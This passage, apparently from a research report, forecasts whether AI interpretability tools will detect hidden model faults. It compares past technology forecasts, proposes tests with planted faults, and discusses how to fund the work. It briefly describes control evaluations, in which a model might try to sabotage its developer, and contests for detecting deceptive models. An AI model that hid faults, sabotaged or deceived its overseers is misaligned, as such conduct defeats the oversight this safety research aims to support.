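Outside users are people who rely on a technology without having promised anything about it. Coalinga's residents drank the water, and doctors ordered cystic fibrosis tests long before 2011. Many people also used explainable AI tools and sparse autoencoders, but often in papers about the tools themselves, so both rows are marked "partly". Interpretability is still used mainly by the companies that develop it. OpenAI's decision to let Goodfire examine its models is some evidence of outside use, although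 Goodfire sells interpretability. The evidence would be stronger if engineers with no interest in interpretability chose a white-box tool because it saved them time.

### Baselines and confidence

Whether a method beats a simple baseline is an especially useful sign early on, because researchers can often check it within weeks. None of the seven disappointments had clearly beaten its baseline. The baseline for Collins's genetic tests was a blood test and questions about John's father, and the baseline for sparse autoencoders was an ordinary probe.

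Losing to a baseline can also make a new technology look less promising than it is. Membranes overtook boiling in the seawater desalination market only after decades of improvement. A loss is therefore stronger evidence against a technology after heavy investment than at the beginning.

The comparison is mixed for diagnosis. Natural language autoencoders helped an investigator who had no training data, but not one who could search the relevant documents. The baseline is still ahead for detection, as was clear when text searches found the 2026 break-ins.

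Confidence is the least useful of the eight signs. It can be scored for only six promises, and it matches the outcome of four. The fusion researchers who drew up the 1976 plan and the transplant specialists who expected pig organs soon were too optimistic despite being close to the work. Insiders' doubts, such as the chemists' objections to assemblers and the warnings in the sparse autoencoder papers, look more informative.

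People who make promises also risk little by sounding confident in public. Brown and Michael note that entrepreneurs can gain from a rise in their company's shares long before anyone knows whether the promise will be kept, while investors, patients and policymakers bear most of the harm if it fails. How researchers spend their own time is a more reliable sign of their confidence. The interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards problems they can help with soon, which suggests that they are confident in interpretability for diagnosis but much less confident that it will provide the complete understanding that would support assurance.

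### Three rules for technological fixes

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University published a shorter list in Nature. They wanted to know why research had done so much more to prevent disease than to teach children to read. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises their three rules:

- The technology must largely embody the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
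- People must be able to assess its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria.
- Research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists.

A vaccine satisfies the rule about cause and effect because it deals with nearly everything that matters for preventing the disease. It works even in a health system that Sarewitz and Nelson call "notoriously dysfunctional." But how well a reading method works depends on the teacher and the school, and no method has stayed dominant for long. Vaccination also had a technical core before anyone understood immunity. It began more than two centuries ago with folk wisdom and trial and error, and researchers have been improving it since.

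Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules overlap with the signs, especially the ones about having few steps, a fixed test and a working technique. They developed the rules from different cases, so the overlap is modest independent support for the signs. Membranes for producing fresh water pass all three rules. A genetic risk test fails on cause and effect, because John still has to give up smoking. A fusion reactor would pass on cause and effect, and its electricity could be measured easily, but it lacked a working technique in 1976, when no reactor core produced more power than it used.

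Interpretability is most like a vaccine when a probe automatically blocks a dangerous action. An auditor's report helps only if someone reads it, believes it, and retrains or withholds the model. Even automatic tools depend on the organisation to keep them on, and Anthropic had turned off its cybersecurity classifiers when the break-ins happened.

Diagnosis does fairly well on uncontroversial criteria, because people can check whether a fault has gone away. Assurance does badly because there is no similar check. Doctors can compare infection rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but if a scanned model causes no catastrophe, nobody can tell whether it would have caused one without the scan. Ordinary probes are the best candidate for a technical core. The rest of the field looks more like the teaching of reading, with researchers disagreeing over whether the basic unit should be neurons,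 features or written descriptions of activations.

Sarewitz and Nelson didn't want governments to abandon research that fails the rules. Sarewitz said such research should be "understood and described as creating fundamental knowledge", with success possible only in the long term and a significant chance of failure. That description fits research towards assurance fairly well, though Amodei's essay was more hopeful.

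Vaccines set a very high standard. *The Vaccine Exception*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls them "an exception, not an exemplar" because it is so clear whether they protect people from disease. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) describe the original rules as a broad heuristic and propose using them to screen technologies as part of a wider selection process. Used that way, the rules can help a funder identify a risky promise, but not estimate its odds of being kept.

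### How often technology forecasts come true

Several researchers have scored larger collections of forecasts and found success rates from 10% to 76%. Much of the difference comes from what they counted as success.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) has the strictest rule about dates. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted date. The genome project's 1990 forecast of completion in 2005 had a 15-year horizon, which allows an error of four and a half years, so completion in 2003 would count as a success. About 38% or 39% of forecasts up to 10 years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

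That is a reason to be wary of expert timetables for interpretability, where the date matters a great deal. But the finding is less secure than it looks. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to 435 forecasts made at least 10 years ahead, on subjects that included population and energy as well as technology. It counted 152 of them (35%) as successes. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for 10 years. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those from experts.

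Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single study published in 1964, and half the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural populations. The gap may therefore exist mainly because populations are easier to predict than inventions. Some of the 1964 forecasts were also hard to score. One was that soldiers would be using a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

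*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported a much more encouraging result. Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score them from 0 to 1. A technology scored 1 if any country had a tested system, sold it commercially or used it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. But a weapon could score 1 without being useful or affordable, and the average doesn't reflect important technologies that the forecasters missed.

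Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, also report that 89% of the forecasts pointed to promising directions for research. A technology can meet that standard without delivering what was promised, as fusion power would have in almost any decade since the 1950s.

For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts judge 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" by 2000. About 45% counted as accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that Kahn and Wiener had probably expected 90% to 95% to come true. Their less successful ideas included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

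MIT Technology Review, which named interpretability a breakthrough in 2026, picked 40 technologies between 2001 and 2005. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up their sales. Only four had passed $10 billion a year, mostly by 2015. Another 21 were below $1 billion, and seven were too vague to score. The magazine had also missed eight technologies that passed $10 billion, including smartphones and cloud computing.

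Even four may be too many, since Funk credited "data mining" with the whole market for big data. But 2015 was too early to judge some picks. Natural language processing, chosen in 2001, was a $1 billion to $5 billion business in 2015 and has since led to chatbots.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Panel judged it good and timely | About 45% |
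| Fye and colleagues | 300 | Happened within 30% of the time horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | Happened within 30% of the time horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | System tested, on sale or in experimental use | 76% (average score) |
| Funk | 40 | Annual sales above $10 billion | 10% |

The same interpretability tool could succeed by one of these rules and fail by another. A prototype that found planted faults in a commercial model would probably satisfy Kott and Perconti's rule. If it arrived in 2036, it would fail the rule Mullins used for forecasts with a range of dates, because Amodei's bet ends in 2035.

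Forecasts about information technology did better than others in several of these studies. In Albright's study, about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy score of 0.87 for sensing, computing and similar technologies, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright suggests that information technology forecasts did better because computing power was already getting cheaper in 1967 and continued to do so.

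Funk has a similar explanation for the technologies that grew large, whether or not the magazine picked them. They relied on chips, memory and internet connections that were already improving fast. Many of the disappointing picks, such as glycomics, were research disciplines rather than products. This supports the idea that a promise is more likely to be kept when a working technique already exists, but Funk found the pattern after seeing which technologies had succeeded and presents it as a hypothesis to test.

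Interpretability is a research discipline too, though it may share some of computing's advantage. AI agents can now label neurons that people would once have had to examine by hand, and the agents will probably get cheaper. But cheaper labels would help only if they were accurate and useful for safety, and nobody has a long-run measure of how well people understand the best models.

### Hindsight and selection

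The 11 promises are in the table because someone wrote about them. Historians are drawn to spectacular failures and important successes, so modest promises leave little record, whether or not they came true. The 101 promising medical findings that Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed avoid this problem, but few other fields have anything similar.

The verdict on futurists' track records can depend on which futurists are sampled. *The track record of futurists seems fine* reports on a project that scored three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, chosen partly because they hadn't become famous just for being right. In *Futurist predictions*, Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he concluded that their record was quite bad.

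Hindsight is a bigger problem for the table. It is easy to see many unsolved steps in a promise we know failed, which probably explains part of that column's perfect score. But US officials doubted Collins's scenario in 1999, and Bricken and colleagues admitted in 2023 that they had no satisfactory measure of success, so a careful reader could have made those entries before the disappointments. Nobody seems to have written down a comparable warning that pig organs would face immune barriers beyond hyperacute rejection.

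The signs also overlap. The entries for a working technique and for outside users match for nine of the 11 promises, since people rarely rely on something that doesn't work. A forecaster who treated them as separate reasons for optimism would count much of the same evidence twice. Few unsolved steps and a measure tied to the benefit also often go together, because a measure is more likely to track the benefit when few steps separate them.

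Hindsight can't bias the interpretability rows, since nobody knows how those promises will turn out, but the ratings still depend on who assigns them. A supporter might change detection's rating for baselines from "no" to "partly", because auditors found that features distinguished an apparent accident from deliberate cheating where the model's written reasoning had not. A critic might change diagnosis's rating for a working technique from "yes" to "partly", because companies choose which successful investigations to publish.

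## A worked forecast for interpretability

Detection is the best payoff to work through in detail because it is the subject of Anthropic's 2027 goal. A supporter and a critic who rate it differently can still agree on how to turn their ratings into a probability, and using the same method shows them which of their disagreements matter. Some inputs to the forecast are counts of past cases, and the rest are judgements, marked as illustrative, for readers to replace with their own.

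### Questions that an outsider could settle

Anthropic's goal of reaching the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 can't be scored as written, because it doesn't specify which problems count. Suppose auditors plant 40 faults in copies of a model, 30 mild and 10 serious enough to do great harm, and a scan finds 26 of the mild ones and 2 of the serious ones. The scan has found 70% of all the faults, which is "most", but only 20% of the serious ones, so anyone who takes "problems" to mean serious problems would say it failed.

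"Reliably" could mean that a second team with the same tools would find the same faults, that the scan rarely flags a sound model, or both. "By 2027" could mean the first day of the year or the last. Amodei's personal bet has a different loophole, because it assumes that the field continues "on its current trajectory". Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities, so if there is no reliable scanner by 2035, he could fairly say that the field's trajectory changed.

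Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company later set a goal of using interpretability in its alignment assessments by 1 October 2026, in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had "moderate confidence" in this part of the goal. On 19 October it retired the goal, noting that all its recent system cards (the documents that accompany new models) featured evidence from interpretability. This shows that auditors used the tools, but Anthropic didn't report whether they had learned anything that behavioural tests would have missed.

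Anthropic's grading of another goal was much clearer. The company had promised an automated way of finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. It compared the two on 8 questions and 3 generations of safeguards, and the automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations. Anthropic graded this goal itself too, but readers can interpret the result because the goal included a specific standard for comparison.

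The questions below do the same for interpretability. The baseline team always gets as much time as the white-box team. It also gets the training data and the chain of thought, and it can question the model.

| Payoff | Deadline | Threshold | Simple baseline | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | End of 2028 | Developers log 20 puzzling behaviours before investigating them. White-box tools lead to a confirmed cause for at least 4 that the baseline team can't explain. | Black-box methods and training data | A panel that votes on each proposed cause |
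| Detection | End of 2032 | Auditors get 50 copies of a leading model with planted faults and 50 without. They catch at least 40 faults, flag at most 5 sound copies, and catch at least 5 faults that the baseline team misses. | Black-box methods and training data | A government institute that plants the faults and keeps the answers |
| Assurance | End of 2035 | Auditors catch all of 75 serious faults that arose in ordinary training and flag at most 5 of 75 sound models. The baseline team misses at least 10 faults. | Black-box methods and training data | A government institute that keeps the answers |

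Catching 40 faults out of 50 would be hard to explain by luck, since the true rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. The assurance test needs more faults because the company that put the chance of a serious fault at 20% needed a scan that catches about 96% of them. A scan with a 96% catch rate would catch 75 in a row only about 5% of the time, so catching all 75 would be good evidence that the true rate is higher. Even this test falls short of assurance, because the judge can include only faults that somebody has already found.

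A panel vote is a reasonable way to settle questions that have no answer key. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey question in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) counts as having arrived once more than half of the panel agree that it exists by a written definition.

The answer to each question is "no" if nobody has run the relevant trial by the deadline. This rule prevents arguments later, but it mixes the chance that the tools work with the chance that somebody tests them, so a forecaster should estimate both.

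### Choosing a base rate

About 5% of the 101 promising medical discoveries led to a licensed treatment. This rate is a good starting point because nobody selected the discoveries based on their outcomes. Getting a licence is also fairly similar to passing the detection test, since an outside body grants it based on trial results.

Other groups of promises and forecasts would give very different starting points. Fye and colleagues found success rates of 14% for long-range forecasts and about 38% for shorter ones. The shorter forecasts cover a period closer in length to the six years until 2032, but many concerned whether an invention would exist, rather than whether it would beat a simpler method. Kott and Perconti's 76% would suit a question about whether anyone will build a prototype scanner, but it is much too high for a question about whether the scanner is good enough to rely on.

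Anthropic's archive of former safety goals is better evidence about whether the company finishes its projects than about whether a research method will work. The company completed three of the four archived goals, which looks equally encouraging, but it archives a goal only after completing or meaningfully changing it, so goals that are still open are missing. It could also achieve some of these goals, such as writing an internal report on data retention, largely by deciding to.

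### Updating on the evidence

A forecaster adjusts the base rate with likelihood ratios. Five successes and 96 failures give odds of 5 to 96. If the evidence about interpretability is six times as likely for a promise that will be kept as for one that won't, the odds become 30 to 96. The probability is then 30 / (30 + 96), or about 24%.

The ratio of 6 could come from the following evidence. The percentages are illustrative.

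| Evidence | Seen in kept promises | Seen in broken promises | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies do much of the research themselves | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| A technique works on part of the problem | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| The technique still loses to a simple baseline | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| All of the evidence, if independent | | | 6 |

We can multiply the ratios only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Companies tend to join projects that already partly work, so the first two rows overlap. Once we know companies are involved, a partly working technique might be only 1.5 times more likely among kept promises, rather than 3 times. The combined ratio would then be 3 and the forecast about 14%.

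Good news is easy to count twice. Interpretability evidence appears in all of Anthropic's recent system cards, presumably because the tools partly work, which the forecaster has already counted. Applying another factor of 3 for the system cards would double the forecast from 24% to 48%.

New results need the same treatment. Cammarata reports that neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters are about as readable as those in Qwen3-32B. This is encouraging, but enthusiasts would probably publish such results even if detection were going to fail, because the danger may lie in how neurons combine. An illustrative ratio of 1.2 would raise the forecast from 24% to 27%. If raters confirmed the finding without knowing which directions were real neurons, a ratio of 2 might be fair, which would raise the forecast to 38%.

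The choice of comparison group matters at least as much as the evidence does.

| Comparison group | Base rate | After a likelihood ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Promising medical discoveries that led to a licensed treatment | 5% | 24% |
| Technology forecasts more than 10 years ahead | 14% | 49% |
| Technology forecasts up to 10 years ahead | 38% | 79% |
| Military technologies that at least reached testing | 76% | 95% |

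The lower rows probably exaggerate the chances, because a likelihood ratio is specific to the group it came from. If most of the military forecasts started from something that partly worked, having a partly working technique would hardly distinguish the successes from the failures, and the ratio should be closer to 1. The medical figure is also uncertain, and its range of 2% to 11% would put the forecast between 11% and 43%.

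### Checking the answer step by step

Another way to forecast is to list the steps that have to happen and multiply their probabilities. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step by the end of 2032 | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults leave traces in the activations that some tool can read | 85% | 85% |
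| The tools catch at least 40 of 50 unfamiliar planted faults in a leading model | 70% | 60% |
| They flag no more than 5 of 50 sound copies | 80% | 48% |
| They catch at least 5 faults that the baseline team misses | 75% | 36% |
| An outside institute gets access to the model and runs the trial | 70% | 25% |

The answer is close to the 24% from the medical base rate, but this is weak confirmation because the same forecaster chose both sets of numbers and could have adjusted one to fit the other. The steps are more useful for showing where people disagree. A critic who thinks that ordinary conversation with a model will keep improving might give the fourth step a 40% chance, which would lower the final answer to 13%.

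Multiplying probabilities can also make almost any outcome look unlikely. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of only 11%, even though 80% sounds generous for each one. Forecasters often forget that success at one step makes success at later steps more likely. For example, a tool good enough to catch 40 faults has a better chance of beating the baseline.

They also leave out unplanned routes, like the one that led from PCSK9 to new cholesterol drugs. If there is a separate 10% chance (an illustrative figure) that companies start building models that are much easier to read, the chance of a working tool rises from 36% to 42%.

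For safety, the 36% matters more than the 25%, since a tool can catch faults whether or not an institute has tested it. Without the test, though, people would have less reason to trust the tool when it found no faults.

Diagnosis has better odds. An illustrative forecast might give a 90% chance that white-box tools lead to several confirmed causes by the end of 2028 and, if they do, a 75% chance that at least four of those are causes the baseline team couldn't find. Together, these give a 68% chance that the tools succeed. If there is also a 70% chance that a developer logs its cases in advance and lets a panel judge them, the chance of a "yes" is 47%.

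Assurance is much less likely than detection because it requires good detection tools and two further steps. Suppose there is a 46% chance of good detection tools by 2035, a 25% chance that researchers then raise the catch rate above 96%, and a 25% chance that they can show the rate holds for natural faults. Multiplying these illustrative figures gives about a 3% chance of assurance.

### When the tools have to be ready

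The deadline for safety is the point at which a hidden fault in a model could cause serious, irreversible harm. Nobody knows when that will be, but forecasts of AI progress give some idea.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

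Some well-informed people expect much faster progress. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10–20% chance of AI research accelerating that dramatically within three years, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, a safety researcher, gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development.

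Podcast guests are not a random sample, and hosts have good reason to invite people with striking views. But expert panels have been too cautious before. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

Something similar happened during the 2026 survey. The panel was forecasting how long the software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success would be by the end of the year, measured by the time they take a human expert. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

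The Institute's definition of AGI also sets a later milestone than safety requires. The models that broke into real computer systems in 2026 couldn't outperform professionals in every occupation, and a somewhat more capable model that still fell short of that standard might do irreversible harm.

The illustrative deadlines below give some weight to both the panel and the podcast guests. The 35% for 2032 is the chance of a working tool, rounded from the step-by-step calculation.

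| Deadline | Chance that this is the deadline | Chance that the tool is ready by then | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 2032 | 30% | 35% | 10.5% |
| 2040 | 50% | 65% | 32.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 45% |

The tool has a 65% chance of existing by 2040, but only a 45% chance of arriving in time. Most of that 45% comes from the scenario in which AI develops slowly. If the deadline is 2028, the tool will probably miss it.

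People can also move the deadline. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes a similar concern at OpenAI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) still lists how well developers can look inside a model as one factor in whether they lose control of it.

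If every deadline moved back two years while interpretability research continued at the same pace, the chance that it would be ready in time would rise from 45% to about 51%. This assumes that the chance of readiness rises steadily between the years in the table and reaches 68% by 2042. A pause by one company would achieve much less, because its competitors could carry on and a pause on general release alone wouldn't stop the company from using new models internally.

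### Whether AI-run research speeds up both sides

The deadline calculation treats progress in AI and interpretability as separate, but AI is starting to do the research in both. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and, according to Patel, concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's research organisation now gets 3.1 days of machine work for every human working day.

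OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines where coding agents help with AI research and where their performance is uneven. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A general speed-up in research could therefore leave some kinds of work almost unchanged.

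Patel argues that AI helps most when a problem is well defined and the answer is easy to check. Much capabilities research fits this description, because companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter, and they can test that by experiment. Parts of interpretability fit too. An agent can delete a neuron and measure the damage, and Cammarata wants to test explanations with experiments "at agentic scale". Explanations of what a model intends are much harder to check, and agents rewarded for convincing explanations might simply get better at convincing people.

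Suppose AI makes checkable work four times as fast and leaves other work unchanged. If 80% of capability research is checkable, a project that used to take one year now takes 0.2 + 0.8/4, or 0.4 years, so the research goes 2.5 times as fast. If only 50% of interpretability research is checkable, a one-year project takes 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 0.625 years, so the research goes 1.6 times as fast. If a dangerous capability and the tool to detect it were each six years away without AI's help, then at these illustrative speeds the capability would arrive after 2.4 years and the tool after 3.75, about 16 months later.

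Interpretability researchers could narrow the gap by giving agents thousands of models with planted faults to practise on. The agents could then check part of their work against known answers. If this raised the checkable share of the work to 80%, interpretability would speed up as much as capability research. But the agents might mostly learn to recognise how researchers plant faults.

Suppose AI-run research raises the tool's chances of being ready by 2028, 2032 and 2040 to 20%, 40% and 70%. Suppose it also makes short deadlines more likely, so that the chances of the three deadlines become 40%, 30% and 30%. The chance of the tool arriving in time falls slightly, from 45% to 41%, even though it is more likely to be ready by each date. These figures are illustrative, and a forecaster who thinks AI will help interpretability more would get a higher answer. But faster interpretability research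 isn't enough by itself to make the forecast more hopeful.

### How the forecast compares with others

Amodei's bet is more optimistic. He gave no probability, but "strongly" might mean about 80%. Assuming a steady rise between the readiness figures for 2032 and 2040 gives only about 46% by 2035. To get from 46% to 80%, Amodei would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of almost 5. Unpublished results could provide some of it, and he may also have had an easier test in mind.

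The forecast fits more easily with the aim Lindsey announced for Anthropic's interpretability team, which is to contribute to safety work within 18 months. A tool could do that by helping investigators explain a few incidents, even if it caught far fewer than 40 of 50 planted faults.

Prediction markets can be less relevant than they look. Smith and the rest of DeepMind's interpretability team announced their change of course in a forum post that displays a link to a Manifold market at 45%. That market is about whether the post will rank among the forum's top fifty of 2025, not whether the new approach will work. The earlier market on Casper's predictions did cover technical achievements, but most of them didn't require catching an unknown fault.

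Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains the nearest thing to an existing forecast about assurance. The report argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. Anthropic gives four arguments for this, each with the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They are based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment, which draws partly on interpretability.

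Several weak arguments can make a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the chance of a serious hidden fault starts at 20%, and each argument is three times as likely to hold for a sound model as for a faulty one. Four independent arguments would reduce the chance to 0.3%. If two of them only repeated the other two, it would be 2.7%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an assurance claim needs evidence about how much its arguments overlap.

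### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The choice of comparison group affects the forecast more than any other single choice. Starting from technology forecasts more than ten years ahead, instead of medical discoveries, raises the chance of passing the detection test from 24% to 49%. A forecaster who could investigate only one more thing should probably look for a better list of past promises.

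The table changes one assumption at a time, but changing two together can move the forecast further. A base rate of 2% and a likelihood ratio of 3 would give a 6% chance of passing, whereas a base rate of 11% and a likelihood ratio of 12 would give 60%. All the inputs are illustrative except the base rates, which come from the medical study.

| Outcome | What varies | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
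| Passes the detection test by the end of 2032 | Base rate of 2%, 5% or 11% | 11% | 24% | 43% |
| Passes the detection test by the end of 2032 | Likelihood ratio of 3, 6 or 12 | 14% | 24% | 38% |
| Passes the detection test by the end of 2032 | Chance of every step 10 points lower, unchanged or 10 points higher | 12% | 25% | 47% |
| Tool arrives in time | Chances of a 2028, 2032 or 2040 deadline of 50/25/25, 20/30/50 or 5/10/85 | 30% | 45% | 59% |
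| Tool arrives in time | Chances of being ready by 2028, 2032 and 2040 of 5/20/50, 10/35/65 or 20/50/80 | 32% | 45% | 59% |

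## What the forecast means for funders and researchers

A funder who accepts the forecast of a 24% chance that interpretability passes the detection test by the end of 2032 still has to consider whether the work needs the grant, how valuable success would be, and what other safety research could do with the same money. Even an 80% chance wouldn't justify a grant if the work would succeed without it. If success were valuable enough, though, a grant might be justified at a 3% chance.

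### What an extra $10 million would change

The marginal value of a grant is how much it raises the chance of success, multiplied by the value of success. The table compares four ways to spend $10 million. For the three interpretability payoffs, the chance of success with the grant is the chance that the tools work, taken from the worked forecast. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Use of the $10 million | Chance without it | Chance with it | Value of success | Expected gain |
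|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 66% | 68% | 5 | 0.1 |
| Detection | 33% | 36% | 30 | 0.9 |
| Assurance | 2% | 3% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Control evaluations | 50% | 55% | 12 | 0.6 |

Control evaluations test whether a developer's safeguards would stop a model that tried to sabotage the developer. One team decides how the model will attack, and another tries to get useful work out of the model safely. This research competes with interpretability for money and people, and it can succeed even if nobody understands the model.

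Diagnosis has the best odds here but is the worst use of the money. AI companies already pay for it to find out why their products misbehave, so a grant changes little. Assurance comes out slightly ahead of everything else, with a 3% chance of success. But if the grant raised that chance from only 2.9%, the gain would be 0.1, the same as for diagnosis, and no forecaster can reliably tell a rise of one percentage point from a rise of a tenth of a point. Funders therefore have good reason to start with small grants for assurance and see what results they produce.

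Researchers can think about their careers the same way. Someone who narrowly beats another good applicant for a job on a company's interpretability team may add very little. The same person might add much more by spending two years planting faults for other people's tools to find, if nobody else wants to do that work.

### Who pays for interpretability now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety outside the AI companies. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Staff time is the main limit on its giving, and it sees more promising projects than people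 to work on them.

Funding estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.8 billion for 2026 across all the funders it lists, compared with roughly $550 million for 2025. These totals include some money twice and cover all of AI safety, not only interpretability.

Interpretability's share is harder to estimate. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on one branch, which applies simple tools to immediate safety problems. If each cost, say, $500,000 a year, including computing, the total would be $15 million to $30 million a year. Coefficient Giving could cover that with about 3% of what it expects to commit in 2026, so another good researcher would probably help this branch more than another $500,000.

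Funders' terms have become more demanding. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for proposals in 21 research areas, marked practical uses of white-box techniques as a favourite area but required applicants to compare them with the strongest black-box methods. It also invited research into why current techniques fail, and warned that proposals for designing more transparent models would face a high bar because the topic's intellectual appeal had been "out of proportion to its tractability".

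Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offered $300,000 to $1 million per project in 2026 for interpretability tools that detect or reduce deception. Projects can last one to three years, and the tools should beat methods that don't use a model's weights. Schmidt Sciences excluded work on improving sparse autoencoders' training objectives unless the work also tested whether the autoencoders helped with monitoring or steering. This rule would have excluded much of the 2024 work on reconstruction error.

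The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds interpretability research, among other subjects. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the fund had £27 million and made its first grants to 60 projects in 8 countries, an average of about £450,000 each if it spent the whole sum. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, and the UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists Anthropic among the other backers. Researchers with a government grant may therefore still depend partly on the companies whose models they study.

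The companies also pay their own teams. These researchers get access to the newest models, but their company decides what is urgent. Anthropic's team has turned to more urgent work, which leaves slower research more dependent on outside funders.

### A contest to measure what white-box access adds

Schmidt Sciences also funded Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams built lie detectors for open language models. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026), a call for people to create the test data, raises the question of how much access to a model's internals adds to black-box tools. Teams in the black-box track could question the suspect model and use a weaker model as a judge. Teams in the white-box track could also read the suspect model's activations.

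EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective* (2026) reports that the team's black-box detector scored 0.926 and its white-box detector 0.945, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EleutherAI led for most of the month, and the team that overtook it on the last day scored about 0.95 and 0.97 respectively. EleutherAI's gap looks bigger when measured by the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, which rose from 83% to 89% with white-box access.

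The team's white-box detector was mostly its black-box detector with an added measure of how strongly the suspect model leaned towards "yes" or "no" when asked whether its own answer was honest. The team used a probe only in certain cases. Each of the five probes it tested gave significantly reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset, rating lies as more honest than the truth. Schmidt Sciences' call had described probes as the best current way to detect deceptive behaviour.

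These scores come from practice data, and the final ranking depends on a hidden test. Many of the lies were about facts the judge could check from its own knowledge. EleutherAI expects this to work less well when the suspect knows far more than the judge, which is when interpretability would be most useful. Schmidt Sciences has said signs of meaningful progress could lead to a much larger investment. I would spend the next million on a contest with lies the judge can't check before paying for more detectors.

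### A $30 million budget in stages

Suppose a foundation has $30 million for interpretability research. It pays out $8 million at first and releases the rest only if the research passes tests agreed in advance. The amounts and thresholds below are illustrative.

| Payoff | First payment | Evidence needed within 18 months | Next payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | $2 million | Of 10 puzzling behaviours logged in advance, white-box tools lead to confirmed causes for at least 2 that a baseline team can't explain | $4 million |
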